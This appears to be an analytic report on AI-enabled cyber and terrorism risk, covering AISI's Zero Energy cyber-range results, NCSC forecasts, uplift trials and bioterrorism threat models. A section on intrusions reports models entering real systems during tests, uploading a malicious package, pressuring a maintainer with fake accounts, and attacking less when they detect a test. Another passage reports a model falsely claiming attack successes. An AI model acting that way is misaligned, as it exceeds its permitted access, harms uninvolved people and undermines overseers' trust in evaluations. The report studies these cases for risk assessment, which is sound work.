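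Attackers also sometimes pretend to be someone else. In April 2015, hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate took the French television network TV5Monde off the air and posted Islamic State propaganda on its social media accounts. It looked like a terrorist group's first destructive cyberattack, but French investigators later traced it to hackers linked to Russian military intelligence.

### The absence of cyberterrorism

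As of May 2026, nobody had confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, despite many official warnings that one was coming. This claim does not cover theft, such as that by Ardit Ferizi, a hacker from Kosovo who stole the personal details of about 1,300 US military and government staff in 2015 and gave them to Islamic State. It also does not cover attacks by states, by people acting alone, or by unidentified perpetrators.

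The absence is still informative, because several of these groups have had money, educated members and decades to try. They may have lacked the skill, or they may not have wanted to, because a bomb kills people and produces frightening pictures, while a hacked computer system may look like an ordinary breakdown that engineers fix by the next day.

Terrorists may have gone 25 years without a destructive cyberattack because they lacked the skill or because they had little interest in hacking. AI matters much more if the obstacle was skill, but the absence of attacks alone can't show which explanation is right. Terrorists usually prefer cheap, simple and reliable weapons, which suggests they had little interest, but that could change because AI may make hacking cheaper and simpler. Applying the rule of three to those 25 years gives a 95 percent upper confidence limit of 12 percent on the annual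 probability of an attack, and even that assumes the next 25 years will be like the last.

Misuse of AI for cyberattacks may still be common even though terrorists seldom hack. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 1,000 criminal gangs, 50 state units and two terrorist groups are willing to attack hospitals' computers. If AI makes all of them more successful, a hospital's risk will rise by nearly the same amount whether or not the terrorists try. A counterterrorism agency could reasonably give cyberattacks a low priority because terrorists seldom hack, but a hospital that did so for the same reason would be making a serious mistake.

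### Zero Energy and other capability tests

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network it has built. The network belongs to an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Earlier simulations included a weakness for models to find, but this one had no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI told each model only to gain control of the research part of the network, and the model had to do this without human help.

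| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The medians come from AISI's technical report, which Zorz summarises in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, a figure that made headlines but isn't typical. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares making a test with passing it. The comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

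The model succeeded in all 12 runs. If its true success rate were 78 percent, that would happen only about 5 percent of the time, so the model is reliable on this network. But all 12 runs used the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how reliable it would be on any other.

The test's conditions mattered as well:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what the public can do with them.
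- The network had automated protection, but no security team was watching or responding.
- The systems had no patches from September 2026 or later, and AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold.
- The models had no internet access.
- The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This left fewer ways in but also less to search.

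Most of these conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor", because better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance might have helped the models. It plans to test separately how well models get into the network and how well they move around inside it, which would show how much the accidental foothold mattered.

The lack of a security team is probably the most important limitation of the Zero Energy test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on individual challenges in finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On avoiding detection, which Zero Energy didn't require, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol 51 percent. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems to conflict with AISI's description of Zero Energy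 as hardened, but the two organizations may use the word differently.

The speed of progress is harder to dispute. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI simulation, which used a small, weakly defended network with a deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives its success rate as three attempts in ten. Seven months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at an AISI simulation with a much better-defended network.

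Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks measured whether a model could exploit a flaw, and the evidence was less clear on finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws found was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May.

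However, Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for these searches, so organisations were looking much harder than before. Nobody ran a control by giving an earlier model the same budget. In curl, widely used software that people had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

### How attackers have used AI

Criminals seem to have gained less from AI than these tests might suggest. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, going back more than 15 years. It found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption. The largest effects were in work that criminals had already automated, such as running fake social media accounts, manipulating search results and carrying out some romance scams.

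The uplift AI provides depends on what else is available. Unskilled criminals found AI coding tools of little use because they could already get ready-made scripts. Skilled criminals used AI mainly for ordinary programming, much as they had used reference guides. Hughes and colleagues also doubt that AI will replace human teachers in these communities, since newcomers value the companionship and sense of identity as much as the knowledge. They also found encouraging signs that models' safeguards were limiting harm.

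The study came out in March 2026, before the strongest current models were released, and it did not cover states or serious organised crime. People who post on forums may also differ from those who make money quietly. The study is good evidence that AI had not transformed ordinary cybercrime by then, but not that this will last.

Anthropic has reported two more dramatic cases. In August 2025 it described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November 2025 it said that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to target about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making only a few decisions in each campaign. Few of the attacks succeeded, partly because Claude sometimes reported successes that hadn't happened.

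These reports don't contradict the forum study, because a few capable users can do a lot with AI while most criminals hardly change what they do. As in biology, the reports leave out anyone the developer failed to notice.

By November 2026 the NCSC was seeing AI agents in attacks across several sectors. According to Martin, the attackers were using software made for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Attackers reportedly used one such tool to compromise the European Commission in October. They exploited no new weaknesses. The NCSC said that following standard security advice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. These attacks are very different from a model doing original research on a hardened network.

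### The NCSC's probabilities

Official cyber assessments are more precise than the UK's terrorism threat levels. NCSC analysts' formal assessments use a yardstick that gives each phrase a range of probabilities, so two ministers who read "highly likely" should have roughly the same number in mind. "Unlikely" means about 25 to 35 percent, "likely" 55 to 75 percent, "highly likely" 80 to 90 percent and "almost certain" at least 95 percent.

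The latest one, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, looks ahead to 2028 and combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the NCSC's judgement that attackers will likely use AI by then to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. On the yardstick, "likely" means a chance of 55 to 75 percent. But without a number for how many organisations attackers would have to hit for it to count as "at scale", people could agree on every attack and still disagree about whether the forecast came true.

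The agency doesn't always seem to use these phrases so exactly. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, describes AI as "unlikely" to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals. On the yardstick, that means a chance of about 30 percent, which is surprisingly high. The chapter also calls it "highly likely" that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency. That would leave a 10 to 20 percent chance that it won't, although within weeks the agency reported that it already had.

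Another difficulty in checking older forecasts is separating the effect of AI from other causes. In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over two years. Checking this would require knowing how many attacks there would have been without AI, because a war could increase attacks, or better defences reduce them, whether or not the agency was right.

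In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months. This warning was easier to test because it had a short deadline. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that in late September software companies were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported that in early November experts had still seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise in attacks.

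These statements are compatible. If attackers switch from manual methods to AI, the number of AI-assisted attacks will rise even if the total stays the same. A forecaster needs both numbers, and the NCSC's announcement gave neither. Still, people revised their view of this question within six months, which is hardly possible with biological attacks.

### What to measure besides human uplift

Researchers designed uplift trials for tasks that a person does with a model's help. If the model can do the whole task after one instruction, the trial mostly measures whether volunteers can give that instruction. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker on Zero Energy. A novice with the same tools could probably do about as well by letting the model work on its own, although Zhang and colleagues found that novices sometimes hindered the model in biology.

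OpenAI has already defined its highest cyber threshold, "Critical", without reference to human uplift. A model meets it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support it.

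Forecasters also need to know how cheaply attackers can use a model, and cost per success is a good measure of that:

cost per success = average cost of an attempt ÷ chance that the attempt succeeds

Suppose an attacker has $10,000 to spend on attacking networks, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The attacker can afford 23 attempts at GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 each, with 2.3 expected successes, or 59 attempts at GPT-6.2 Astra's $168, with 5.9 expected successes. The cost per success falls from $4,290 to $1,680, but a trial that measured only the success rate would show no difference between the models.

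These prices leave out the attacker's other expenses and the risk of arrest, which may be what deters some criminals. A failed attempt may also cost more than a successful one, because the model keeps going until it reaches its time or spending limit.

Autonomy can be measured as the skilled human time needed for each success. If every intrusion takes ten hours of an expert's time, 100 intrusions take 1,000 hours, about half a year's work. If each takes only six minutes of the expert's time, one person can do all 100 in ten hours. Greater autonomy therefore raises the number of attempts (A) in the misuse forecast, even if each attempt is no more likely to work. SaferAI's cyber models have a term for attempts, so they could use this measure.

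An attacker's speed matters mostly relative to the defenders' speed. Once a software company publishes a patch, attackers can start working on the flaw while organisations install it. An organisation is exposed from the day an attack is ready until the day it installs the patch.

| | Installs the patch after 14 days | Installs the patch after 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Attack ready after 10 days | 4 days exposed | Not exposed |
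| Attack ready after 1 day | 13 days exposed | 4 days exposed |

In this invented example, the slow organisation's exposure more than triples when the attacker gets faster. To be as safe as before, the organisation would have to install patches in five days instead of 14. That is why the NCSC responded to Zero Energy by focusing on defenders' habits. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install patches in hours.

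AI also helps software companies find and fix flaws, and the maintainers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, patched more than 1,000 flaws in one month. But a patch protects only the organisations that install it, and a hospital may be unable to restart its equipment every time a new patch arrives. Governments could learn a lot from regularly publishing how long different kinds of organisation take to install urgent patches and how quickly attackers begin to exploit the flaws those patches fix.

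### Intrusions without a hostile user

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into the real computer systems of organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. This happened during security tests, and Martin notes that the models mostly used basic methods.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four such cases. Testers had told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

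Real organisations suffered intrusions even though the testers had no hostile intent. A capability–intent score would therefore put the threat at zero, and safeguards that look for malicious users wouldn't have helped.

Another case suggests that it would be difficult for analysts to give the model itself an intent score. In a July test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when AISI later replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Terrorism analysts treat a group's own statements as a leading sign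 of its intent, but here the model's statements were a poor guide to its actions.

The methods that engineers use for accidents fit better:

expected intrusions = test runs × chance that real systems are within reach × chance that the model then enters one

If each of 10,000 runs has a 1 percent chance of a connection mistake, and the model has a 5 percent chance of entering a real system after such a mistake, the expected number of intrusions is five. (These figures are also invented.) Halving the rate of connection mistakes would halve that number, whatever the reason for the model's behaviour. The calculation is close to an event tree for a reactor, except that a model, unlike a faulty valve, searches for a way through.

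The last term is also hard to estimate from tests. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs more often described the situation as a test. If they attacked less partly because they detected the test, their attack rate could be higher in a real system that doesn't look like a test.

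## Choosing the attacker and the attack to worry about

The accidental intrusions of summer 2026 had no hostile user, so anyone who had prepared only for hostile users had prepared for the wrong danger. More generally, a threat model is wrong if it differs so much from the real danger that people who prepare for one are badly prepared for the other. An analyst can make any of these three errors without the others:

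- **Wrong actor.** The analyst watches foreign terrorists, but the attacker works in a government laboratory.
- **Wrong method.** The analyst prepares for nerve gas, but the attacker drives a truck into a crowd.
- **Wrong scale.** The analyst expects thousands of deaths and there are five, or expects dozens and there are thousands.

Biosecurity specialists have argued for years about which attackers and methods to worry about. In the 2000s, some feared that amateurs might create organisms in home garages, a fear that *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) lists among the field's "myths". Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studies terrorism and technology, wrote in CTC Sentinel (2022) that the main new risks come from expert insiders, groups backed by hostile states, and people who experiment irresponsibly. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* (2011) suggested that low-tech methods may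 attract bioterrorists most, although biosecurity discussions focus on high-tech research.

### The inflation argument

Threat inflation means presenting a threat as likelier or more harmful than the evidence supports. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin of Coventry University made the case that this is happening with AI and terrorism in the May 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. The terrorism analyst Peter Bergen told much of the same history in CTC Sentinel that September. The argument goes like this:

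1. After 2001, officials warned that terrorists would use weapons of mass destruction, and later that they would carry out devastating cyberattacks.
2. Terrorists mostly kept using simple tools.
3. Warnings about AI also describe what terrorists could do more than what they have done.
4. Governments should therefore discount these warnings until there is better evidence.

The first premise is easy to support. Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. The National Interest's *The 9/11 Anniversary* cites a survey in which almost three-quarters of more than 200 business and government executives thought a major terrorist strike on the United States was likely before the end of 2004. By 2009 President Obama was warning that terrorists could cause "mass disruption" with a few keystrokes.

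Plenty of evidence also supports the second premise. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. The CIA officer who led operations against the bombers told Bergen that the blasts were killing people but the chlorine was not. Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and at one point controlled more people than live in New York City, but it produced only weak mustard gas. Islamist plotters in Britain, Germany and India tried to make the poison ricin, and none managed to use it. By contrast, one man with guns killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, and another with a truck killed 14 in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025.

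This record partly reflects good defence, since American forces killed or captured many of the chlorine bombers, but it may also reflect a lack of effort. The National Interest article says that, according to evidence found in 2001, al-Qaeda's whole budget for weapons of mass destruction was between $2,000 and $4,000. But Glazzard and colleagues say the group invested "significant resources" in this work. If it spent only $4,000, we can learn very little from its failure about how hard the weapons are to make.

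For the third premise, Glazzard and colleagues argue that AI has so far made terrorists more efficient at things they could already do, such as writing propaganda and researching targets. They found many scenarios in which AI produces a new kind of attack but little evidence of a workable path from a chatbot's answer to a weapon.

The conclusion is less certain than the premises. Two exaggerated warnings are a small sample, and both were about particular groups and weapons. Those mistakes are a reason to ask for evidence about AI, but we can't infer from them what AI can do.

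### Iraq and availability cascades

The Iraq war shows how much harm a wrong threat model can do. American and British leaders feared that Saddam Hussein would give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists, and Glazzard and colleagues call this fear a major part of the justification for the 2003 invasion. Iraq had no such weapons. The war and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members, according to Bergen's article. They also helped bring some of Saddam's former officials together with al-Qaeda members in the group that later used the chlorine bombs.

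Glazzard and colleagues worry that fear of AI could build up through an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. When someone expresses a fear in public, other people find it more plausible because they have heard it. Some of them repeat it, which makes it more plausible still, so the belief can spread without anyone lying or adding new evidence.

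Suppose an official thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a group has a biological weapon, and that a report of such a weapon is twice as likely if the group has one as if it doesn't. One report should raise the estimate to about 2 percent, and five independent reports should raise it to about 24 percent. But if all five reports repeat the claim of a single defector, the right estimate is still about 2 percent.

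Beliefs of this kind can last a long time without new support. Polls collected by the Cato Institute show that just after September 11, more than 70 percent of Americans thought another attack with large loss of life was likely in the near future, and the figure was still that high in late 2013. A cascade could explain this, but people may have had other reasons for their answers.

People can also disregard a correct warning because it conflicts with a popular belief. In the summer of 2001, senior Bush administration officials were so preoccupied with hostile states such as Iraq that they discounted repeated CIA warnings about al-Qaeda.

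### Why the past may be a poor guide

One reply to the inflation argument draws on those ignored warnings. Before September 11, a typical terrorist attack killed a handful of people, and an analyst who expected the next one to do the same would have been badly wrong. Bergen quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

The example only partly supports those who fear new technology, though. CSIS points out that the attackers combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attacks. Someone who expected terrorists to keep using familiar tools would have been roughly right about the method but wrong about the scale.

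An epidemic could also do much more harm than any terrorist attack so far. Righetti estimates that an epidemic started by one person or a very small group with an engineered virus might kill about 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. At 2.5 million deaths, even a 1 in 1,000 chance per year amounts to 2,500 expected deaths a year. A sceptic therefore has to show that such an attack is extremely unlikely, which is much harder than showing that terrorists usually prefer guns. CSIS shares most of the sceptics' doubts but still thinks that a small probability of catastrophe justifies "sustained vigilance".

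The most direct challenge to the inflation argument is that AI may be removing a barrier that kept past attacks rare. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism has been rare and weak mostly because of technological limits, and that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. If so, the number of past attacks is a poor guide to how many people would attack once it became easier. Glazzard and colleagues accept part of this reply. They say that chemical, biological and radiological attacks have been so rare largely because the weapons are difficult to make and use.

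In CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (July 2026), Adam Hadley, who runs the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, draws the opposite conclusion from another of their points. He agrees that terrorists like tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt, but argues that a downloaded AI model without safeguards is all of these things, and that no company can watch what its user does with it. This is a good reason to expect terrorists to use AI, but not yet a reason to expect a biological attack, because laboratory work is neither cheap nor simple even if the software is.

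Bergen recounts the history of exaggerated warnings but accepts much of the case for concern, concluding that terrorists will "likely be able to create pathogens" in a way that earlier militants could not. Bergen cites AI-designed viruses that Stanford scientists made in August 2026, which could be used to kill harmful bacteria, and notes that terrorists are often well educated. In a 2006 study of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks, more than half had been to university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees. (A study of major attacks tends to select capable people, and most of the technical graduates were probably not biologists.) Bergen adds that creating entirely new viruses is still highly complex and requires special laboratories.

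Bergen takes the new warnings seriously partly because they come from leaders of the AI industry and not from politicians. That is a fairly weak reason. AI executives know more about their models than the Bush administration knew about Iraq's weapons, but they also benefit when people think those models are powerful. Trials that compare people with and without AI are better evidence than the reputation of whoever gives the warning.

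### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Both sides cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars and a policy of recruiting talented scientists. It killed 13 people when it released the nerve agent sarin in the crowded Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, and its biological weapons did even less harm.

For sceptics, Aum's failure shows that money and scientific training aren't enough. But Aum also shows that a well-funded group can want to kill enormous numbers of people and keep trying after it fails. CSIS thinks cults and nihilists are the larger danger in biology because they don't have supporters whom an epidemic might kill or alienate. A good AI model might have helped Aum a lot if its scientists failed because they couldn't work out what was going wrong in the laboratory, but it would have helped much less if the cause was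 secrecy, haste or bad management. This question is part of the wider dispute about tacit knowledge, which one case can't settle.

The anthrax letters of October 2001 killed five people. They contained the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great" and arrived within weeks of September 11, so they shaped President Bush's belief that terrorists were now using weapons of mass destruction. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher for the US government, was solely responsible. Ivins died in 2008, before any trial. If the FBI was right, the biological attack that people had feared did happen, but the attacker was not who they expected.

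Bergen notes that the Orlando gunman, who had no training from a terrorist group, killed about ten times as many people as one of America's leading experts on biological weapons, whose anthrax killed five. That comparison supports the sceptics' view that simple weapons are deadlier in practice. However, the anthrax was mailed to a few journalists and politicians, so the low death toll may reflect the sender's aims more than an expert's abilities.

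The two cases also suggest different safeguards. Ivins already had the knowledge he needed and access to highly secure laboratories, so a chatbot filter would have made almost no difference. Vetting staff and controlling access to dangerous materials would have been more useful. Aum had to learn as it went, and its members might well have asked a chatbot for help.

### Numbers, skill and intent

In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson use a simple mathematical model to work out which kind of attacker is the most likely source of a biological disaster. They treat an attack as a chain of steps from intention to release, and assume that powerful actors are much rarer than weak ones but more likely to succeed at each step. If there are many steps, the culprit will probably be a powerful actor, but weak actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number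 of steps falls.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 10,000 weak actors and ten powerful ones each make one attempt. A weak actor has a 20 percent chance of succeeding at each step, and a powerful one has a 90 percent chance.

| Chain | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| Six equally hard steps | 0.64 | 5.3 |
| Three equally hard steps | 80 | 7.3 |
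| Six steps, five easy and one very hard | 0.59 | 3.0 |

In the bottom row, both kinds of actor have a 90 percent chance at the five easy steps, but at the hard step a weak actor has a one in 10,000 chance and a powerful actor has a 50 percent chance. Making five of the six steps easy for weak actors has hardly helped them. Sandberg and Nelson also found that, in general, the hardest step mainly limits actors.

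AI's effect on the ranking therefore depends on which steps it makes easier. In the first row, if AI doubles the weak actors' chance of success from 20 to 40 percent at each of the three steps that people can do on a computer, their expected successes rise from 0.64 to 5.1, almost as many as the powerful actors have. If AI doubles their chance at all six steps, their expected successes rise to 41.

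Montague (2023) argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that one step in creating a new biological agent with global effects is so much harder than the others that only well-resourced attackers who intend harm could do it. Japan's use of plague to cause an epidemic in China during the Second World War, described in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), gives some support for worrying about states. Montague's conclusion is less reassuring about known agents because it concerns only new ones.

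Sandberg and Nelson's model needs an estimate of how many people at each level of power would try to attack. Righetti provides one, dividing potential attackers into three groups and estimating how many in each could make a virus in a laboratory and how many of those would try each year. The last column shows the product of the central estimates, without subtracting attempts that are stopped.

| Group | People | Able to make a virus, without AI → with AI | Would try each year, per million able | Expected attempts a year |
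|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.009 → 0.018 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.006 → 0.132 |
| Other people | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.002 → 0.040 |

Without AI, the biologists are the largest source of attempts, even though there are few of them. With the AI Righetti imagines, ordinary graduates become the largest source by a wide margin, partly because more of them can make a virus and partly because Righetti assumes easier access doubles the rate at which they try. The rates of intent are the weakest numbers in the table. If graduates were a tenth as willing as Righetti assumes, they would make 0.013 attempts a year with AI, fewer than the biologists. The 200 million other people would then become the largest source.

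The ranking matters because different attackers call for different precautions. If poorly resourced attackers are the main danger, the Effective Altruism Forum essay's proposals, such as screening DNA orders and better AI safeguards, make sense. Montague would put more effort into intelligence work to find the few large research programmes that could succeed. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* applies the same logic to publication. Scientists can share easily discovered facts if the only likely attackers are a few experts, who probably know them already, but even those facts can be risky to publicise if there are many unskilled attackers.

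### Bombs, drones and propaganda

Several terrorism specialists think AI companies focus too much on biological threats. In *Overlooking the obvious*, published in Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues that terrorists are most likely to use AI to make conventional attacks more effective. Islamic State members have asked AI for help with bombs and with remote-controlled vehicles to deliver them. Brobst wants AI companies to hire experts on conventional weapons and to consider a threat's probability as well as its size.

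Brobst compares the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing with the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, and attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and logistics. AI could help with all three. But the Oklahoma City bombers learned from military training, manuals and a novel, decades before chatbots existed. The comparison shows that knowledge can make a bombing far deadlier, but it doesn't show that attackers need AI to get that knowledge.

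*Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) finds that neither the main risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats terrorism as a separate risk. OpenAI's framework does mention terrorists as possible users of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three companies ban terrorist use in their usage policies, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested models for extremist content. The companies therefore address terrorism, but they have made fewer formal commitments about it than about the risks their frameworks list separately.

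For its pilot benchmark, Tech Against Terrorism sent simple text requests to 27 AI models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. The requests covered 26 of the about 150 kinds of terrorist misuse on its list. Hadley reports that about a third of the responses contained help with weapons or mass-casualty plots that a normal web search would not have turned up. Models fulfilled 17 percent of requests that came with a harmful purpose and 42 percent of the same requests when they came with a research purpose.

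Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and getting firearms. The explosives figure suggests that developers haven't neglected conventional weapons altogether. The low refusal rate for edged weapons may not matter much, since hardly anyone needs help to use a knife, but the rate for improvised chemical weapons is more worrying.

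The test behind Hadley's headline result had no human volunteers, so it can't show how much more anyone could do with the extra information, which Hadley calls "uplift". Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight, including two whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. If each model gave the same number of responses, those two could account for up to seven of the roughly 33 percentage points in the headline result. Most people use a few popular closed chatbots, so the average model in the test isn't the one a typical attacker would try first. But the testers sent each request only once and didn't try to trick the models, so persistent users would probably get more help.

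Tech Against Terrorism has also found more than 30 real cases in which AI gave practical help to terrorists or other violent attackers. These cases are linked to more than 70 deaths. This is far more evidence of actual use than exists for AI-assisted biological attacks, though the attackers might have killed as many people without AI.

Propaganda and recruitment are harder to assess because they work indirectly. CSIS expects AI to matter most in these areas and in terrorist organisations' routine work. Chatbots can translate messages, tailor them to different audiences and keep lonely people talking for months. Jaswant Singh Chail discussed his plan to kill the Queen with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend before he went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. But a researcher told DW in July 2026 that there wasn't necessarily evidence that AI was causing more people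 to become terrorists. Glazzard and colleagues add that terrorists must compete harder for attention because AI lets everyone produce more content, and that religious extremists may lose credibility if a machine writes their sermons.

If AI helps recruiters, it increases the number of willing actors (N in the misuse forecast) for every kind of attack. If the new recruits were like the old ones, a 10 percent rise in N would add 10 percent to the expected harm from both bombs and pathogens. So even developers who care only about biological weapons have a reason to study recruitment.

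### Expected harm and the next million dollars

Developers can reply that they should set priorities by expected harm rather than frequency. Righetti estimates that, without added safeguards, AI able to coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning for an attack would cause about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. If conventional terrorism kills 8,000 people a year, AI would have to make it two and a half times as deadly to add that many deaths.

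This is a good reply to anyone who simply counts attacks, but it depends on a very uncertain number. Righetti puts total expected deaths with such AI between 1,200 and 305,000 a year. A 15 percent increase in deaths from conventional terrorism would match the bottom of that range.

The reply also leaves out how much good additional spending would do. Suppose AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year through biology and 400 through conventional attacks. Another $1 million might cut the first figure by 0.1 percent, because many people already work on it, and the second by 5 percent, because almost nobody does. The money would save 12 lives a year in biology and 20 in conventional terrorism. A company could reasonably spend most of its safety budget on biology and the next $1 million on conventional attacks. Brobst and Heath show that conventional terrorism gets less attention, but neither shows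 that work on biology has taken money away from it.

As the Iraq war illustrates, expected-harm arguments can also make almost any policy look sensible if the feared harm is large enough and nobody has to defend the probability or consider the downsides of acting. These arguments are much safer to rely on when the response has few downsides, as with a narrow filter, and when the people who made the estimate are willing to lower it.

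### When to demote a threat model

Assessors should write down in advance what evidence would make them move a threat model up or down the list, or drop it, to show that they are willing to change their minds. Sceptics need to do this too, because someone who dismisses every new case as AI only making attackers more efficient can't learn anything from the next one.

| Threat model | Reason to demote it | Reason to promote it |
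|---|---|---|
| A novice uses AI to make a known virus | Large trials of current models rule out a gain of 10 percentage points | A trial finds a gain that large |
| A trained biologist uses AI to overcome a technical problem | Biologists do no better with AI on complete laboratory tasks | Biologists with AI finish tasks that similar biologists can't finish without it |
| A terrorist group uses AI to carry out deadlier bombings | Investigators keep finding that plotters who used AI already had working instructions | Groups succeed with methods that they had tried and failed to use before |

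Righetti assumes a 10-point gain for science and engineering graduates, which is the figure in the first row. In Active Site's trial of mid-2025 models, the upper end of the 95 percent interval was 6.9 points, although most of the volunteers had not yet graduated. An assessor who had committed to this test could have given the novice threat model lower priority for those AI models, but would have to test it again for the much stronger AI models that followed.

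A decision to rank a threat lower can go out of date quickly. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the studies available in December 2024 and found that chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with the internet alone. They asked researchers to study the whole chain from information to release, and left open the possibility that later models would be more dangerous. Within about a year, biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 did twice as well on a written virology task as those with only the internet. That result was enough to reopen the question of whether chatbots increase the risk from trained biologists, although it wasn't evidence about the whole chain.

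For the same reason, an assessor who gives a threat model lower priority should still run one inexpensive test of it whenever a much more capable AI model comes out.

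## Overclassification and secrecy

Assessors can drop a wrong threat model only if they see the evidence against it, and much counterterrorism evidence is secret. Overclassification means classifying information whose disclosure would do little harm, or giving information a higher classification than it needs. American officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on whether they expect its disclosure to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security.

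Overclassification is easy to confuse with other practices. Suppose a government tests a chatbot and finds that it gives novices no useful help with making a virus. Officials overclassify only if they make this result secret when publishing it would have done little harm. If they call the chatbot dangerous despite the result, they have rated the threat too high. If the developer responds by refusing to answer vaccine researchers, it is blocking harmless users. A developer that hides its training methods from competitors is practising ordinary company confidentiality.

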